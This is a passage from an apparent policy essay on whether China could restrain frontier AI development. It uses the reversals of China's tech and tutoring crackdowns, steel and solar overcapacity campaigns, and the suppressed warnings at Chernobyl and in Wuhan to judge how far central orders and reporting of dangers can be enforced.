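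The government began to retreat in March 2022, when Chinese technology shares were collapsing, partly because of the crackdown and partly because of lockdowns and fears that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies. On March 16 Liu He's financial committee, which had ordered the crackdown on cryptocurrency mining ten months earlier, promised to finish dealing with the platforms soon and to consult more carefully about policies that affect markets. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose by 22 percent that day. Didi returned to the app stores in January 2023, and regulators closed the Ant case that July with a fine of about 7 billion yuan. In February 2025 Xi told leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma in the front row, that private business had broad prospects.

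### Zhang's explanation

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers an explanation for such reversals in *High Wire* (2024). She describes Chinese regulation as a pyramid, with the leadership at the top, regulators below it, and companies and the public further down. Regulators take their cues from the top, so while the leadership wants growth, regulators leave successful companies alone, and problems build up that the leaders hear little about. When a crisis or scandal eventually gets the leaders' attention, they signal that they want action. Agencies then compete to show zeal, because their standing depends on pleasing the leadership, and courts rarely restrain them. Their combined actions go further than anyone intended. Investors panic, growth suffers, and the leadership signals regulators to ease off.

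The platforms fit this account closely. China's antimonopoly law took effect in 2008, but regulators barely used it against internet companies for twelve years. They did not stop Didi from buying Uber's Chinese business in 2016, although the companies had not sought approval. Then, within a few months of Ma's speech, the central bank, the competition authority and the internet regulator were all pursuing platforms. A smaller episode in December 2023 repeated the cycle in weeks. A media regulator published draft limits on spending in video games, Tencent and its rival NetEase lost about $80 billion in market value, and the regulator soon removed the draft from its website.

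Zhang's theory fits tutoring less closely. Enforcement surged and faded as Zhang would expect, and officials relaxed it when jobs became scarce. But the government had not been lax before 2021, and its 2018 inspections had already coincided with a large fall in tutoring. The leadership also wrote the detailed 2021 rules itself, so agencies were not reading too much into a vague signal. Five years later, the ban has not been repealed. The theory seems better at explaining how strictly officials enforce a rule than whether the leadership keeps it.

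The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because laxity, crackdown and retreat are all consistent with it and it does not specify how long each will last. Still, the general pattern it describes is discouraging for anyone hoping that Beijing would restrain AI. Concentrated power allows sudden decisions, but it also leaves few independent bodies to maintain them when the leadership's priorities change. Restraint on AI would have to last through recessions, which is when Beijing eased its measures against both tutoring and platforms.

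### Why these industries were easy to hit

The companies were easy to find. Large tutoring chains had storefronts, licenses and published accounts. A stock exchange stopped Ant's listing with one decision, and a handful of app stores could cut Didi off from new customers. Large AI training runs are also hard to hide, so the black market in tutoring is a poor guide to what would happen if they were banned. It is a better guide to what would happen to AI research, which skilled people can continue in small groups if they still have a reason to.

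The companies also lacked political protection. Nobody in the army or the main economic ministries depended on tutoring, and the industry paid tax equal to well under 1 percent of value-added tax revenue. Ant had enemies because it competed with state banks for customers. None of these restrictions gave a foreign power a military advantage. Foreign rivalry was even a reason to act against Didi, since officials worried that a New York listing might expose Chinese data to the American government.

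Frontier AI differs on both counts, because the government wants its own leading models and fears falling behind the United States. But the government valued the platforms too. In 2017 the science ministry named Alibaba and Tencent to a "national team" for AI, yet this did not protect either company. Alibaba's shares lost about four fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. This is good evidence that Xi will hurt a national champion, at considerable cost, if he thinks the company threatens financial stability or the Party's authority.

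But the government was restricting how these companies lent money, treated merchants and handled data. It did not tell them to stop improving their technology. Officials wanted them to put less effort into loans and shopping discounts and more into chips and other advanced technology, to strengthen China against its rivals. The guests at Xi's 2025 meeting reflected that preference and included the founders of the telecom and chip company Huawei and the AI developer DeepSeek. A week later, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, about twenty times its fine.

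## China's attempts to cut output in steel, solar panels and electric cars

Steel mills, solar factories and carmakers have many defenders in government, unlike the tutoring companies, because they employ millions of people and pay taxes to the cities where they operate. Even so, the central government has spent a decade telling these industries to close plants, produce less or stop selling at a loss. Their response is a better guide than the tutoring case to what would happen if Beijing ordered AI developers to slow down while the provinces still wanted them to grow.

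### The steel closures of 2016

In 2015 China's mills could make about 1.2 billion metric tons of crude steel a year but made 803.8 million, according to the trading site metaljunction. Prices had collapsed and many companies were deep in debt. In February 2016 the State Council said it would close 100 to 150 million tons of capacity within five years and allow no new steel projects. Local governments had to shut outdated plants and merge, restructure or liquidate failing companies, according to Steel Technology's *China details plan to combat steel overcapacity* (2016).

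The provinces promised to close more steel capacity than Beijing had asked for. Hebei province alone planned to close 100 million tons, according to Kallanish's *Chinese provinces' capacity reduction promises exceed national goal*. The State Council reported closures of 65 million tons in 2016, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017), and officials said the total had reached 150 million tons by the end of 2018, two years early. Steel output still rose, reaching a record 1.053 billion tons in 2020, according to Xiao's *China crude steel output falls below 1 billion tonnes*. That was 31 percent more than in 2015.

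The government had set its steel target for capacity, about a third of which was idle, so a local government could meet its quota by closing furnaces that were not running. Greenpeace East Asia (2017) published an analysis by Custeel, a Chinese steel consultancy, which counted 85 million tons of closures in 2016 and found that only 23 million tons had been operating. Companies also restarted 54 million tons of idle capacity and opened 12 million tons of new capacity. Custeel put the net increase in operating capacity at 36.5 million tons, although these figures imply 43 million. Within three weeks, it said that parts of the report were inaccurate. The finding that operating capacity grew is still believable, because steel production rose by 1.2 percent that year, as Feng reported on the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

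Output could have risen even if everyone had followed the plan. The industry ministry also wanted mills to use 80 percent of their capacity by 2020, up from 70 percent, according to SteelOrbis. If China had closed 150 million tons of capacity and run the remaining 1.05 billion at 80 percent, it would have made 840 million tons, more than in 2015. To make the 1.053 billion tons it produced in 2020, every remaining furnace would have had to run at full capacity all year. More likely, the official count missed some furnaces, or companies built new ones that were larger than those they replaced.

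Illegal mills also distort the figures. In the first half of 2017 the government closed small furnaces, with a capacity of about 140 million tons, that melted scrap into low-grade steel without permission. Official statistics had left out most of their production. When licensed mills took over their customers, recorded output rose even though the country was not using more steel. The true increase between 2015 and 2020 was therefore smaller than the recorded 31 percent, perhaps by tens of millions of tons. Closing an illegal plant may also do little to reduce production, since a legal one can fill its orders.

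Beijing mainly wanted to restore steel prices and profits, and by that standard the policy worked, since both recovered in 2017 and 2018. A government that wanted to reduce steel output would have needed a different target.

### Why local officials protect their companies

In 1988 the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg offered an explanation, which became known as fragmented authoritarianism, for why Beijing's orders change on their way down. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992) summarize the idea in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*. Below the very top of the Chinese state, a decision often needs the consent of several bodies that cannot give each other orders, so they bargain. The reforms of the 1980s also let local governments raise money outside the central budget, which made them less responsive to instructions. The leaders keep some power,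 but what they learn and what happens to their orders depend heavily on the officials below them.

Scholars built this model mostly on interviews with economic agencies, and hardly any had access to the security services or to the Party secretaries who run provinces. The model therefore fits steel well, but it might not describe a halt to AI training that the leadership treated as a matter of national security.

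Taxes give local officials a strong reason to protect factories. Local governments keep half of the value-added tax they collect, which a company owes on roughly the difference between its sales and its purchases of goods and services. Wages and interest don't reduce the bill, so a mill can lose money every year and still bring in revenue for its city. If it closed, the city would lose that revenue, workers would lose their jobs, and local banks would be left with bad loans.

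The evidence on whether economic growth helps officials get promoted is more mixed. The economists Li Hongbin and Zhou Li'an found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their provinces' economies had grown quickly. Victor Shih and colleagues later found no such link in the Party's highest ranks, where connections, education and tax collection mattered instead. Either way, an ambitious official has a reason to keep a large taxpayer open. Beijing can change officials' incentives by making one target count for careers, as it did with cryptocurrency mining, but officials then look for the easiest way to meet that target, which in steel was to close idle furnaces.

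Xi has since made more decisions himself, and *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines how far policymaking under him has moved from the old model. Local governments still protect local companies. In *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China's Export Chaos*, Zhai (2026) blames this protection for the price war among Chinese carmakers.

### Caps on steel output

Beijing eventually limited steel output as part of its effort to reduce carbon emissions. In the first half of 2021, mills produced almost 12 percent more than a year earlier. Officials then told them not to exceed their 2020 total, and mills cut production so sharply in the second half that they finished the year about 3 percent below it. A slump in the property market began at about the same time, so the order was not the only cause of the drop, but mills had rarely cut production so quickly before.

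Steel output has mostly fallen since then. In 2025 it was about 961 million tons, 9 percent below the 2020 record, and regulators banned new capacity for 2025 and 2026. Output fell another 2.9 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 725 million tons, according to China Daily's *Steel sector shifts to high-quality development amid market headwinds* (2026). Silva (2026) reports in *Global crude steel production falls by 1.1% in October* that China's October output was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier.

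The fall in steel output is the best evidence that China can restrain an industry that local governments want to keep, but weak demand probably caused much of it. Chinese demand for steel fell by 6.9 percent in 2025, while output fell by only 4.3 percent, according to the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects*. If the output caps had been the main constraint, output should have fallen at least as fast as demand. Instead, mills sold the surplus abroad, and exports rose by 6.7 percent in the first eleven months of the year. The caps may have stopped mills from exporting even more. Qianlong's *今年前三季度 我国钢铁品种不断调整优化* (2026), a state television report, says that voluntary output control went fairly well in 2026, but its source is the steelmakers' own association.

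Foreign governments could count the steel arriving at their ports, so they did not have to trust Beijing's production figures. In April 2026, negotiators for the European Union's member states and parliament agreed to cut steel import quotas by about 47 percent and double the duty on imports above the quotas to 50 percent. A country worried about another country's AI training has no similar way to protect itself at the border.

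### The drive against involution

Since mid-2025 Beijing has been trying to stop what Chinese officials call involution, competition in which companies keep cutting prices and nobody gains. On July 1, 2025, a Party commission led by Xi called for ending disorderly low-price competition and closing outdated plants. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars were among the main targets. Chinese companies dominate all three industries, partly because local governments helped them build far more factories than they could use.

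In solar, officials concentrated on polysilicon, the purified silicon used in most solar panels. At first prices rose, from about 35 yuan a kilogram before the July meeting to more than 50 by the end of the year. In December the largest producers set up a joint company to buy and close surplus plants. A month later the market regulator warned them that agreeing on prices or production could break the antimonopoly law. The regulator thus discouraged one way of making the cuts that other officials wanted, as the theory of fragmented authoritarianism would predict.

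The price gains did not last. By late July 2026 polysilicon sold for 30 to 32 yuan a kilogram, down more than 40 percent from the start of the year, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). That was below the average production cost and slightly below the price before the campaign began. Solar factories were running at about 40 to 60 percent of capacity.

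The government responded with more detailed rules. In July it issued three mandatory standards, including tighter limits on energy use, which will take effect in January 2027 and should force out inefficient factories. It also backed a common method for calculating costs, so that regulators could tell when a company was selling below cost. In August eight leading polysilicon producers, including Tongwei, GCL Tech and Daqo, promised not to sell below cost, according to Willis (2026) in *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing*. Zhang (2026) reports in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* that the promise covered bids for contracts as well as ordinary sales. A week later the polysilicon price was still 31.5 yuan, according to CFi.CN's *多晶硅反内卷倡议落地 Q4价格温和修复可期* (2026).

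In November Tongwei's chairman, Liu Hanyuan, acknowledged that ministries and trade associations had worked hard but with little effect. Yicai's *刘汉元：多晶硅行业最有条件“反内卷”成功* (2026) quotes Liu as saying that the solar industry was using about 50 percent of its capacity. Demand had also collapsed. China installed 110 gigawatts of solar power in the first nine months of 2026, down from 240 a year earlier. At the end of July, producers held about 522,000 tons of unsold polysilicon, enough, at roughly two grams per watt, for more than twice the solar capacity China installed in those nine months. Even if every producer kept its promise, buyers would have little reason to pay more until the stock shrank.

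Carmakers were no easier to restrain. In June 2025, after BYD had cut some prices by as much as a third, 17 manufacturers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days. This made it harder to fund discounts by paying suppliers late, but the discounts continued. In September 2026 three regulators extended the effort to exports and told companies to avoid sharp price swings abroad, according to *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance* (Yu, 2026). On October 15 officials from four departments called in more than 30 carmakers and again urged them to resist irrational competition, according to *China urges automakers to resist irrational competition, ensure product safety* (People's Daily, 2026).

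The price war continued that month. Tesla had just taken 5,000 yuan off its Model 3, and Mercedes-Benz and Audi were selling electric models for less than 300,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026). Car sales in China had fallen by 22 percent that year. Gasgoo compares the carmakers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by cheating, whatever the others do, although all would gain if nobody cheated. Regulators could solve this by punishing anyone who cut prices too far, but they have mostly held meetings and issued warnings.

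In January 2026 officials also warned battery makers against price wars and reckless expansion, but demand for grid-storage batteries was booming. Lithium-ion battery production in October was 30 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Промышленное производство в Китае выросло на 5,3 проц. за первые 10 месяцев* (2026). Because factories could sell what they made, officials had little reason to hold them back.

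In all three industries, Beijing was trying to make companies more profitable and encourage them to compete on technology. The same approach to AI might end price wars between chatbot companies and leave them with more money for research.

### Provincial support for AI

Xi has noticed that AI could end up with too much capacity, as solar panels did. In July 2025 he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Several provinces were already competing for data centers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, for example, offered cheap electricity to data centers that used Chinese chips.

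If Beijing ordered provinces to reduce their computing power, they could respond as they did with steel, by scrapping idle capacity. Suppose a province has 100,000 AI chips, of which 30,000 are idle, and must cut the total by 20 percent. It could scrap 20,000 idle chips and put the other 10,000 to work, which would raise the number running from 70,000 to 80,000. This is a realistic problem because many Chinese data centers have stood partly empty. To prevent it, inspectors would need to limit the training itself, which is harder to measure than tons of steel.

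Provinces have less reason to protect data centers than steel mills, however. A finished data center employs few people, so closing one would not put thousands of potential protesters out of work. Beijing would also have far fewer companies to watch, since hundreds of companies make steel but only a handful of Chinese developers can train models near the frontier. Those developers also depend on advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and the central government can influence who gets them by approving imports and directing the output of domestic factories. A polysilicon producer, by contrast, mainly needs silicon and electricity, which China has in abundance.

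The polysilicon industry is a rough test of how much easier it is to cut output when only a few companies are involved. According to Liu, China has the great majority of the world's capacity, and five or six companies there own more than 80 percent of it. Liu thinks restraint has a better chance in polysilicon than anywhere else, both because there are so few producers and because limiting their output limits the whole solar industry. So far, having few producers has made it easier to get them all to sign a promise, but it has not brought prices back up.

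Polysilicon producers also have a stronger motive for restraint than AI developers would. If they all cut production, prices and earnings would rise, and there are few foreign competitors to take their customers. A Chinese AI developer that stopped training new models would fall further behind its American rivals unless they stopped too, and Beijing has no authority over them.

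## Warnings held back at Chernobyl and in Wuhan

Beijing could easily find out about surplus steel or mines that used a lot of power, because officials already count tons and kilowatt-hours. New dangers rarely appear in routine statistics, so leaders depend on an engineer or doctor to notice something odd and on everyone in between to pass the message up. Specialists noticed the danger early both at Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor exploded in 1986, and in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified Covid. In both places, the people who most needed the warning got it too late.

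### The flaw in the reactor

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Operators control this chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, lowering them into the core to slow the reaction and raising them to speed it up.

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows through a stack of graphite and carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. Other effects limited this feedback during normal operation, but not at low power with few control rods in the core.

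The rods could make this worse, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. When they lowered the rod, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction near the bottom of the core sped up before the rest of the rod could slow it.

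The rods moved at about 0.4 meters a second, so they took around three seconds to push out the water and 18 seconds to go all the way in. Soviet researchers later calculated that if nearly all the rods started from the top, an emergency shutdown would speed up the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

In the early hours of April 26, 1986, the staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The reactor's output had dropped much further than planned, and they had raised almost all the control rods to keep it running. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which began lowering the rods. Within three seconds the output had passed 530 megawatts, up from about 200 when the test began, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The reactor then exploded. The IAEA's advisers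 could not establish for certain what started the surge, but thought lowering the rods had probably been decisive.

### Who knew about it

In November 1975 an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. But in May 1976 a commission of the ministry responsible for the design concluded that safety depended on shutting the reactor down fast enough to offset the effect of steam. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the reactor, wanted a second, faster shutdown system. Nobody installed one until after Chernobyl, and the people running the other RBMKs were not told the real cause of the Leningrad accident.

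The operators did get a new rule requiring them to shut the reactor down if the absorbing power left in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that below the limit the shutdown system itself could become dangerous. They also could not easily check whether they were obeying the rule, because the computer that calculated the figure was about 50 meters from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. On the night of the accident they broke the rule, probably without knowing by how much.

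In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the effect of the rods directly. According to a letter on Forgotten Chernobyl, a website that translates Soviet documents, lowering 24 emergency rods at first sped up the reaction by 3 percent of the amount that would make it run away. The letter adds that tests at two of the Chernobyl reactors, including the one that later exploded, had found a slightly smaller effect.

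These numbers were small, which may be why so few people worried. But the Kurchatov Institute warned that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and promised to limit how many rods they could fully raise, but he never imposed the limit. According to the IAEA, many in the industry believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur, and the issue was apparently forgotten.

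The leading designers and scientists knew about the flaw in the Chernobyl reactor, and some described it plainly in writing, so the disaster was not simply a case of frightened subordinates hiding the truth from their bosses. But the experts had not worked out how bad the flaw could be, partly because Soviet computers and software were poor. They were also under pressure to produce electricity. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry that had designed the reactor. Nobody outside the industry had both the information and the authority to insist on repairs.

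The repairs were not especially hard. Within about six weeks of the explosion, the industry announced a list of them, including resetting the switches at the top so that most rods would always stay at least 1.2 meters inside the core. Engineers had proposed similar limits more than two years earlier.

### After the explosion

Officials first reported to Moscow that the reactor was intact. In Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people about three kilometers away, children went to school that Saturday as usual. Buses began evacuating the town at 2 p.m. the next day, more than 36 hours after the explosion. Officials held the usual May Day parade in Kyiv on May 1 and waited until the next day to order everyone within 30 kilometers of the plant to leave.

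The Soviet government had still said nothing publicly on the morning of April 28, when a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers from Chernobyl. The Swedes soon ruled out a leak at Forsmark, used wind patterns to trace the radioactivity to the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow, where officials at first denied knowing of any accident. At nine that evening, state television broadcast a statement a few sentences long. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not address the public about Chernobyl until May 14.

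In August 1986 Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that an extremely unlikely series of violations by the staff had caused the accident. They did not mention the flaw in the rods, although reports to the Soviet government's inquiry had identified design defects by early June. The agency's safety group found the explanation plausible. The group's report, INSAG-1, went to member governments with the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986), a note dated September 24.

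Foreign physicists then tried to reproduce the accident on computers. Some could not simulate a surge as large as the one in the Soviet data with steam alone, and they identified the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. In 1990, after Gorbachev had loosened censorship, the Soviet nuclear regulator appointed a commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg, which listed many safety standards that the reactor had violated.

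The IAEA's advisers reprinted that commission's findings in their 1992 report, known as INSAG-7, and shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and to a poor "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Some of the actions that INSAG-1 had listed as violations broke no rules. For example, INSAG-1 said the staff had ignored a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such ban existed.

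The advisers still faulted the staff for starting the test at far too low an output and changing the procedure on the spot. A Soviet court had sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, to ten years in prison. He rejected even this criticism in a reply published by Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that if a reactor can explode in conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to ban it from operating.

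Freer speech also let the public restrain the nuclear industry, as the political scientist Jane Dawson described in her 1996 book *Eco-Nationalism*. In September 1988, thousands of Lithuanians formed a human ring around the Ignalina plant, and the authorities gave up building a third reactor there. They abandoned a plant in Crimea the following year, and in 1990 Ukraine's parliament voted for a moratorium on new reactors.

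The Soviet Union thus did slow its nuclear program, but under public pressure and while Moscow was losing control. Some of that pressure came from opposition to rule from Moscow. Dawson argued that opposing reactors had been a relatively safe way to express it, and that the anti-nuclear movements faded once the republics became independent. Ukraine lifted its moratorium in 1993, and Lithuania kept Ignalina running until it had to close the plant as a condition of joining the European Union.

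### Wuhan before the lockdown

On December 24, 2019, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent lung fluid from a pneumonia patient to a commercial laboratory. Three days later the laboratory phoned to report a new coronavirus, according to *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a Congressional Research Service chronology. SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, was also caused by a coronavirus. Also on December 27, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, told her superiors that three members of one family had an unexplained pneumonia. The family cluster suggested that the disease was infectious.

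On December 30 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about the cases, and somebody leaked it online within 12 minutes. That afternoon Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central, drew a red circle around the word SARS on a patient's test result and sent a picture of it to colleagues. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, passed the picture on to his former classmates. By the next morning Chinese journalists had confirmed the notice was genuine, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak from a machine translation of one of their articles. The city published its first statement that day, reporting 27 cases. It also alerted Beijing, which sent experts.

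The news had traveled quickly until then, largely because people had leaked it, and the authorities now moved against those people. On January 1, 2020, Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors, and the provincial health commission reportedly ordered laboratories to stop testing samples from the city and destroy those they had. A hospital official reprimanded Ai on January 2 and told her not to discuss the cases even with her husband. The next day the police made Li sign a letter admitting to false statements that had disturbed social order.

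The central government imposed its own restrictions. On January 3 the National Health Commission reportedly told institutions to publish nothing about the disease and to hand over or destroy their samples. A government may have good reasons to control who handles a dangerous virus, but those reasons don't explain the ban on publishing. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had worked out the virus's genetic sequence on January 2, and foreign laboratories needed it to design tests. They got it on January 11, when a team led by Zhang Yongzhen of Fudan University in Shanghai posted its own version online. The next day the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" without saying why.

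Meanwhile, the official case count went down. The city reported 59 cases on January 5. It issued no updates from January 6 to 10, while Wuhan's legislature held its annual session. On January 11 it lowered the total to 41, and it reported no new cases until the provincial legislature had finished meeting in the city on January 17. Hospital staff were falling ill throughout. One patient who had surgery on January 7 infected 14 of them.

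A case abroad changed the leadership's view. On January 13 Thailand confirmed that a traveler from Wuhan had the virus. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. He called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, according to a memo obtained by the Associated Press and described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). The memo said that the virus might be spreading between people and that all regions "must prepare for and respond to a pandemic."

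On January 15 China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention began its highest level of emergency response without announcing it. The same day Li Qun, the head of its emergency center, said on state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. On January 18 more than 40,000 households in one Wuhan neighborhood held a potluck banquet for the Lunar New Year.

The public learned on January 20 that the virus was passing from person to person, when Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, said so on television. Xi Jinping ordered officials that day to make containing it a priority. At 2 a.m. on January 23, the authorities announced that they would lock down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, at 10 a.m. The mayor estimated that five million people had already left.

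The teleconference took place 18 days after the laboratory's phone call. The leadership told the public six days later, and the city was closed only three days after that. The speed of the closure supports the view that a centralized state can act fast once its leaders have decided.

The six days are harder to judge. Ray Yip, a former head of the American CDC's office in China, told the Associated Press that the delay was not unreasonable because officials were doing the right things in private. They were handing out test kits and telling hospitals to open fever clinics. But they had not warned the public, so people did not know to avoid gatherings such as banquets.

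### Why the reporting system failed

China had tried to prevent this after SARS, which it took more than two months to report to the WHO. The government built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national CDC, and it was meant to stop local officials from holding up the news.

The system worked best for diseases already on the official list, and officials added the new one only on January 20. Until then, someone had to decide whether an unexplained pneumonia counted. In Wuhan, hospital staff had to go through their supervisors before reporting a case, and confirmation required both a positive test and genetic sequencing in Beijing. Investigators also concentrated on people who had visited the seafood market where several early patients worked. Anyone who caught the virus from a relative or a patient was therefore unlikely to count as a case, and officials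 then cited the lack of such cases as evidence that the virus was not spreading between people.

The problem extended beyond local officials. The national CDC's internal bulletins recorded no new cases from January 5 until January 17, and the Associated Press could not determine whether Wuhan had failed to report cases or Beijing had failed to record them. In Shenzhen, far to the south, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung had confirmed by January 12 that six members of one family were infected. Yuen said he told the CDC at every level, but Shenzhen's first case did not appear in the official count until January 19. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, complained that he could not legally release information without authorization from above.

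A faster reporting channel doesn't help much if people are afraid to use it or if the officials who receive reports set too strict a standard for them. The same would be true of a hotline for reporting dangerous AI models.

### What the delay cost

In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated the effect of the delay. They simulated the spread of the virus among 340 Chinese cities, using phone location data to estimate travel between them. They used data from the early weeks in Wuhan to estimate how fast the virus spread before the restrictions. Then they simulated starting all the restrictions earlier, including travel bans, isolation of patients and social distancing. Acting one week earlier would have reduced cases by about 66 percent, two weeks earlier by 86 percent and three weeks earlier by 95 percent.

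A simple calculation gives roughly the same results. If infections multiply by 2.7 every week, acting one, two or three weeks sooner avoids 63, 86 or 95 percent of them. At the same rate, acting six days sooner would have avoided a little over half.

But the model's estimates hold only if the government could have imposed the same restrictions earlier and people would have obeyed them just as well. On January 2, three weeks before the lockdown, Wuhan had announced 27 cases and no deaths. No government would have closed a city of 11 million people on that evidence, even if every doctor had spoken freely. By January 16, one week before the lockdown, two days had passed since Ma told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic. The 95 percent estimate therefore depends on foresight that nobody had, but the 66 percent estimate is a fair measure of the harm caused by the leadership's own hesitation.

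### The dictator's dilemma

In the 1990s the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma. Rulers who frighten people cannot tell how much support they have, because nobody dares to criticize them. What they hear becomes less reliable as their power over their subjects grows. Wintrobe was writing about political loyalty, but the idea also applies to technical dangers.

Suppose an official discovers a fault. Reporting it will damage the official's career by an amount C. Keeping quiet will do no damage unless the fault comes to light, which would do greater damage, D. If the probability of exposure is p, the official does better by keeping quiet whenever pD is less than C. For example, if being caught is ten times as damaging as reporting, the official does better by hiding any fault with less than a 10 percent chance of being exposed. This is worrying for rare disasters, because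 each warning sign will probably lead to nothing.

Leaders can try to correct this by punishing concealment more severely. But they often punish whoever was in charge when the disaster happened, which makes any bad news dangerous to report. In February 2020 the Chinese Communist Party removed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei province, along with the province's two top health officials. Officials elsewhere could have concluded that they should report outbreaks early, or only that they could be removed for having one.

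Wuhan fits the theory fairly well. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that the police announcement had intimidated the entire medical profession. Daniel Mattingly of Yale said that growing repression under Xi had made local officials more reluctant to pass on bad news. But the theory doesn't explain everything. Xi later said he had given instructions on the outbreak at a meeting on January 7, a week before the teleconference. If so, the leaders already knew of the outbreak but hadn't grasped how serious it was, and the January 3 order against publishing had made it harder for outside scientists to tell them.

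### How concealment ends

Democracies also wasted time in early 2020. After January 20 it was public knowledge that the virus was spreading between people, yet in the following weeks the United States sent out faulty test kits and failed to build up medical supplies. On January 24 President Trump publicly thanked Xi for China's transparency. These governments had the information and failed to act on it, so an open society can complete the first of the five steps and still fail at the second.

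Companies everywhere also hide faults. The operator of the Fukushima plant in Japan falsified safety records for years. The closest parallel to Chernobyl comes from the United States. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. A few months later, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. He urged the company to alert its other customers, but it did not. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same company, made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

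Before the Three Mile Island accident, a private company in a democracy left its operators as ignorant as the Soviet ministry left the staff at Chernobyl. But afterward, President Carter appointed an outside commission that could compel witnesses to testify. It published an account of the ignored warning seven months after the accident, whereas the Shteynberg commission reported five years after Chernobyl. The IAEA's director general wrote in the foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

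Lawsuits can also reveal warnings that an organization has held back. General Motors knew for about a decade that an ignition switch in some of its cars could cut the engine while people were driving. The parents of a driver who died sued the company, and their lawyer did not work for General Motors and had nothing to fear from it. An engineer working for the parents discovered that the company had quietly changed the part, and General Motors then recalled the cars in 2014.

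In all these cases the truth came out only after people had died or a reactor had melted, so courts and outside commissions can't guarantee that a first disaster will be prevented. Secrecy also didn't stop the Soviet industry from fixing its reactors, since it began changing the control rods while still blaming the operators. But Soviet citizens and foreign governments had no good way to judge whether the remaining RBMKs were safe.

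The Chinese authorities partly corrected themselves. On January 28, 2020, the Supreme People's Court wrote that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the "rumors" and started wearing masks. Li died of Covid on February 7, and after widespread public anger, an official investigation led the police to withdraw his reprimand. The investigation covered the treatment of Li but not Beijing's order against publishing. In March, a Chinese magazine printed Ai's account, which disappeared from the magazine's website the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service.

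The secrets at Chernobyl and Wuhan became impossible to keep once radioactive dust reached Sweden, in two days, and an infected traveler reached Thailand. A dangerous AI model leaves no such evidence abroad while it stays in its data center. Other governments would have to hear about it from the developer, from inspectors whom the developer's government had agreed to admit, or from an employee willing to take the risk that Li took.

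## Pandemic lockdowns and the evidence on regime type

After the delays in Wuhan, the city locked down, and governments around the world soon did the same. By April 2020 most governments had closed schools and told people to stay home, at enormous cost, to contain the virus. Political scientists rarely get to compare so many governments responding to the same threat. If autocracies enforce costly policies more decisively than democracies, they should have acted sooner, had better compliance and seen fewer deaths.

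### Strict rules and obedience

Autocracies seem to have acted sooner early in the pandemic. In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) looked at how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces and ordered people to stay home, all of which limit people's rights. Democracies reacted more slowly, and the most solidly democratic countries were especially slow.

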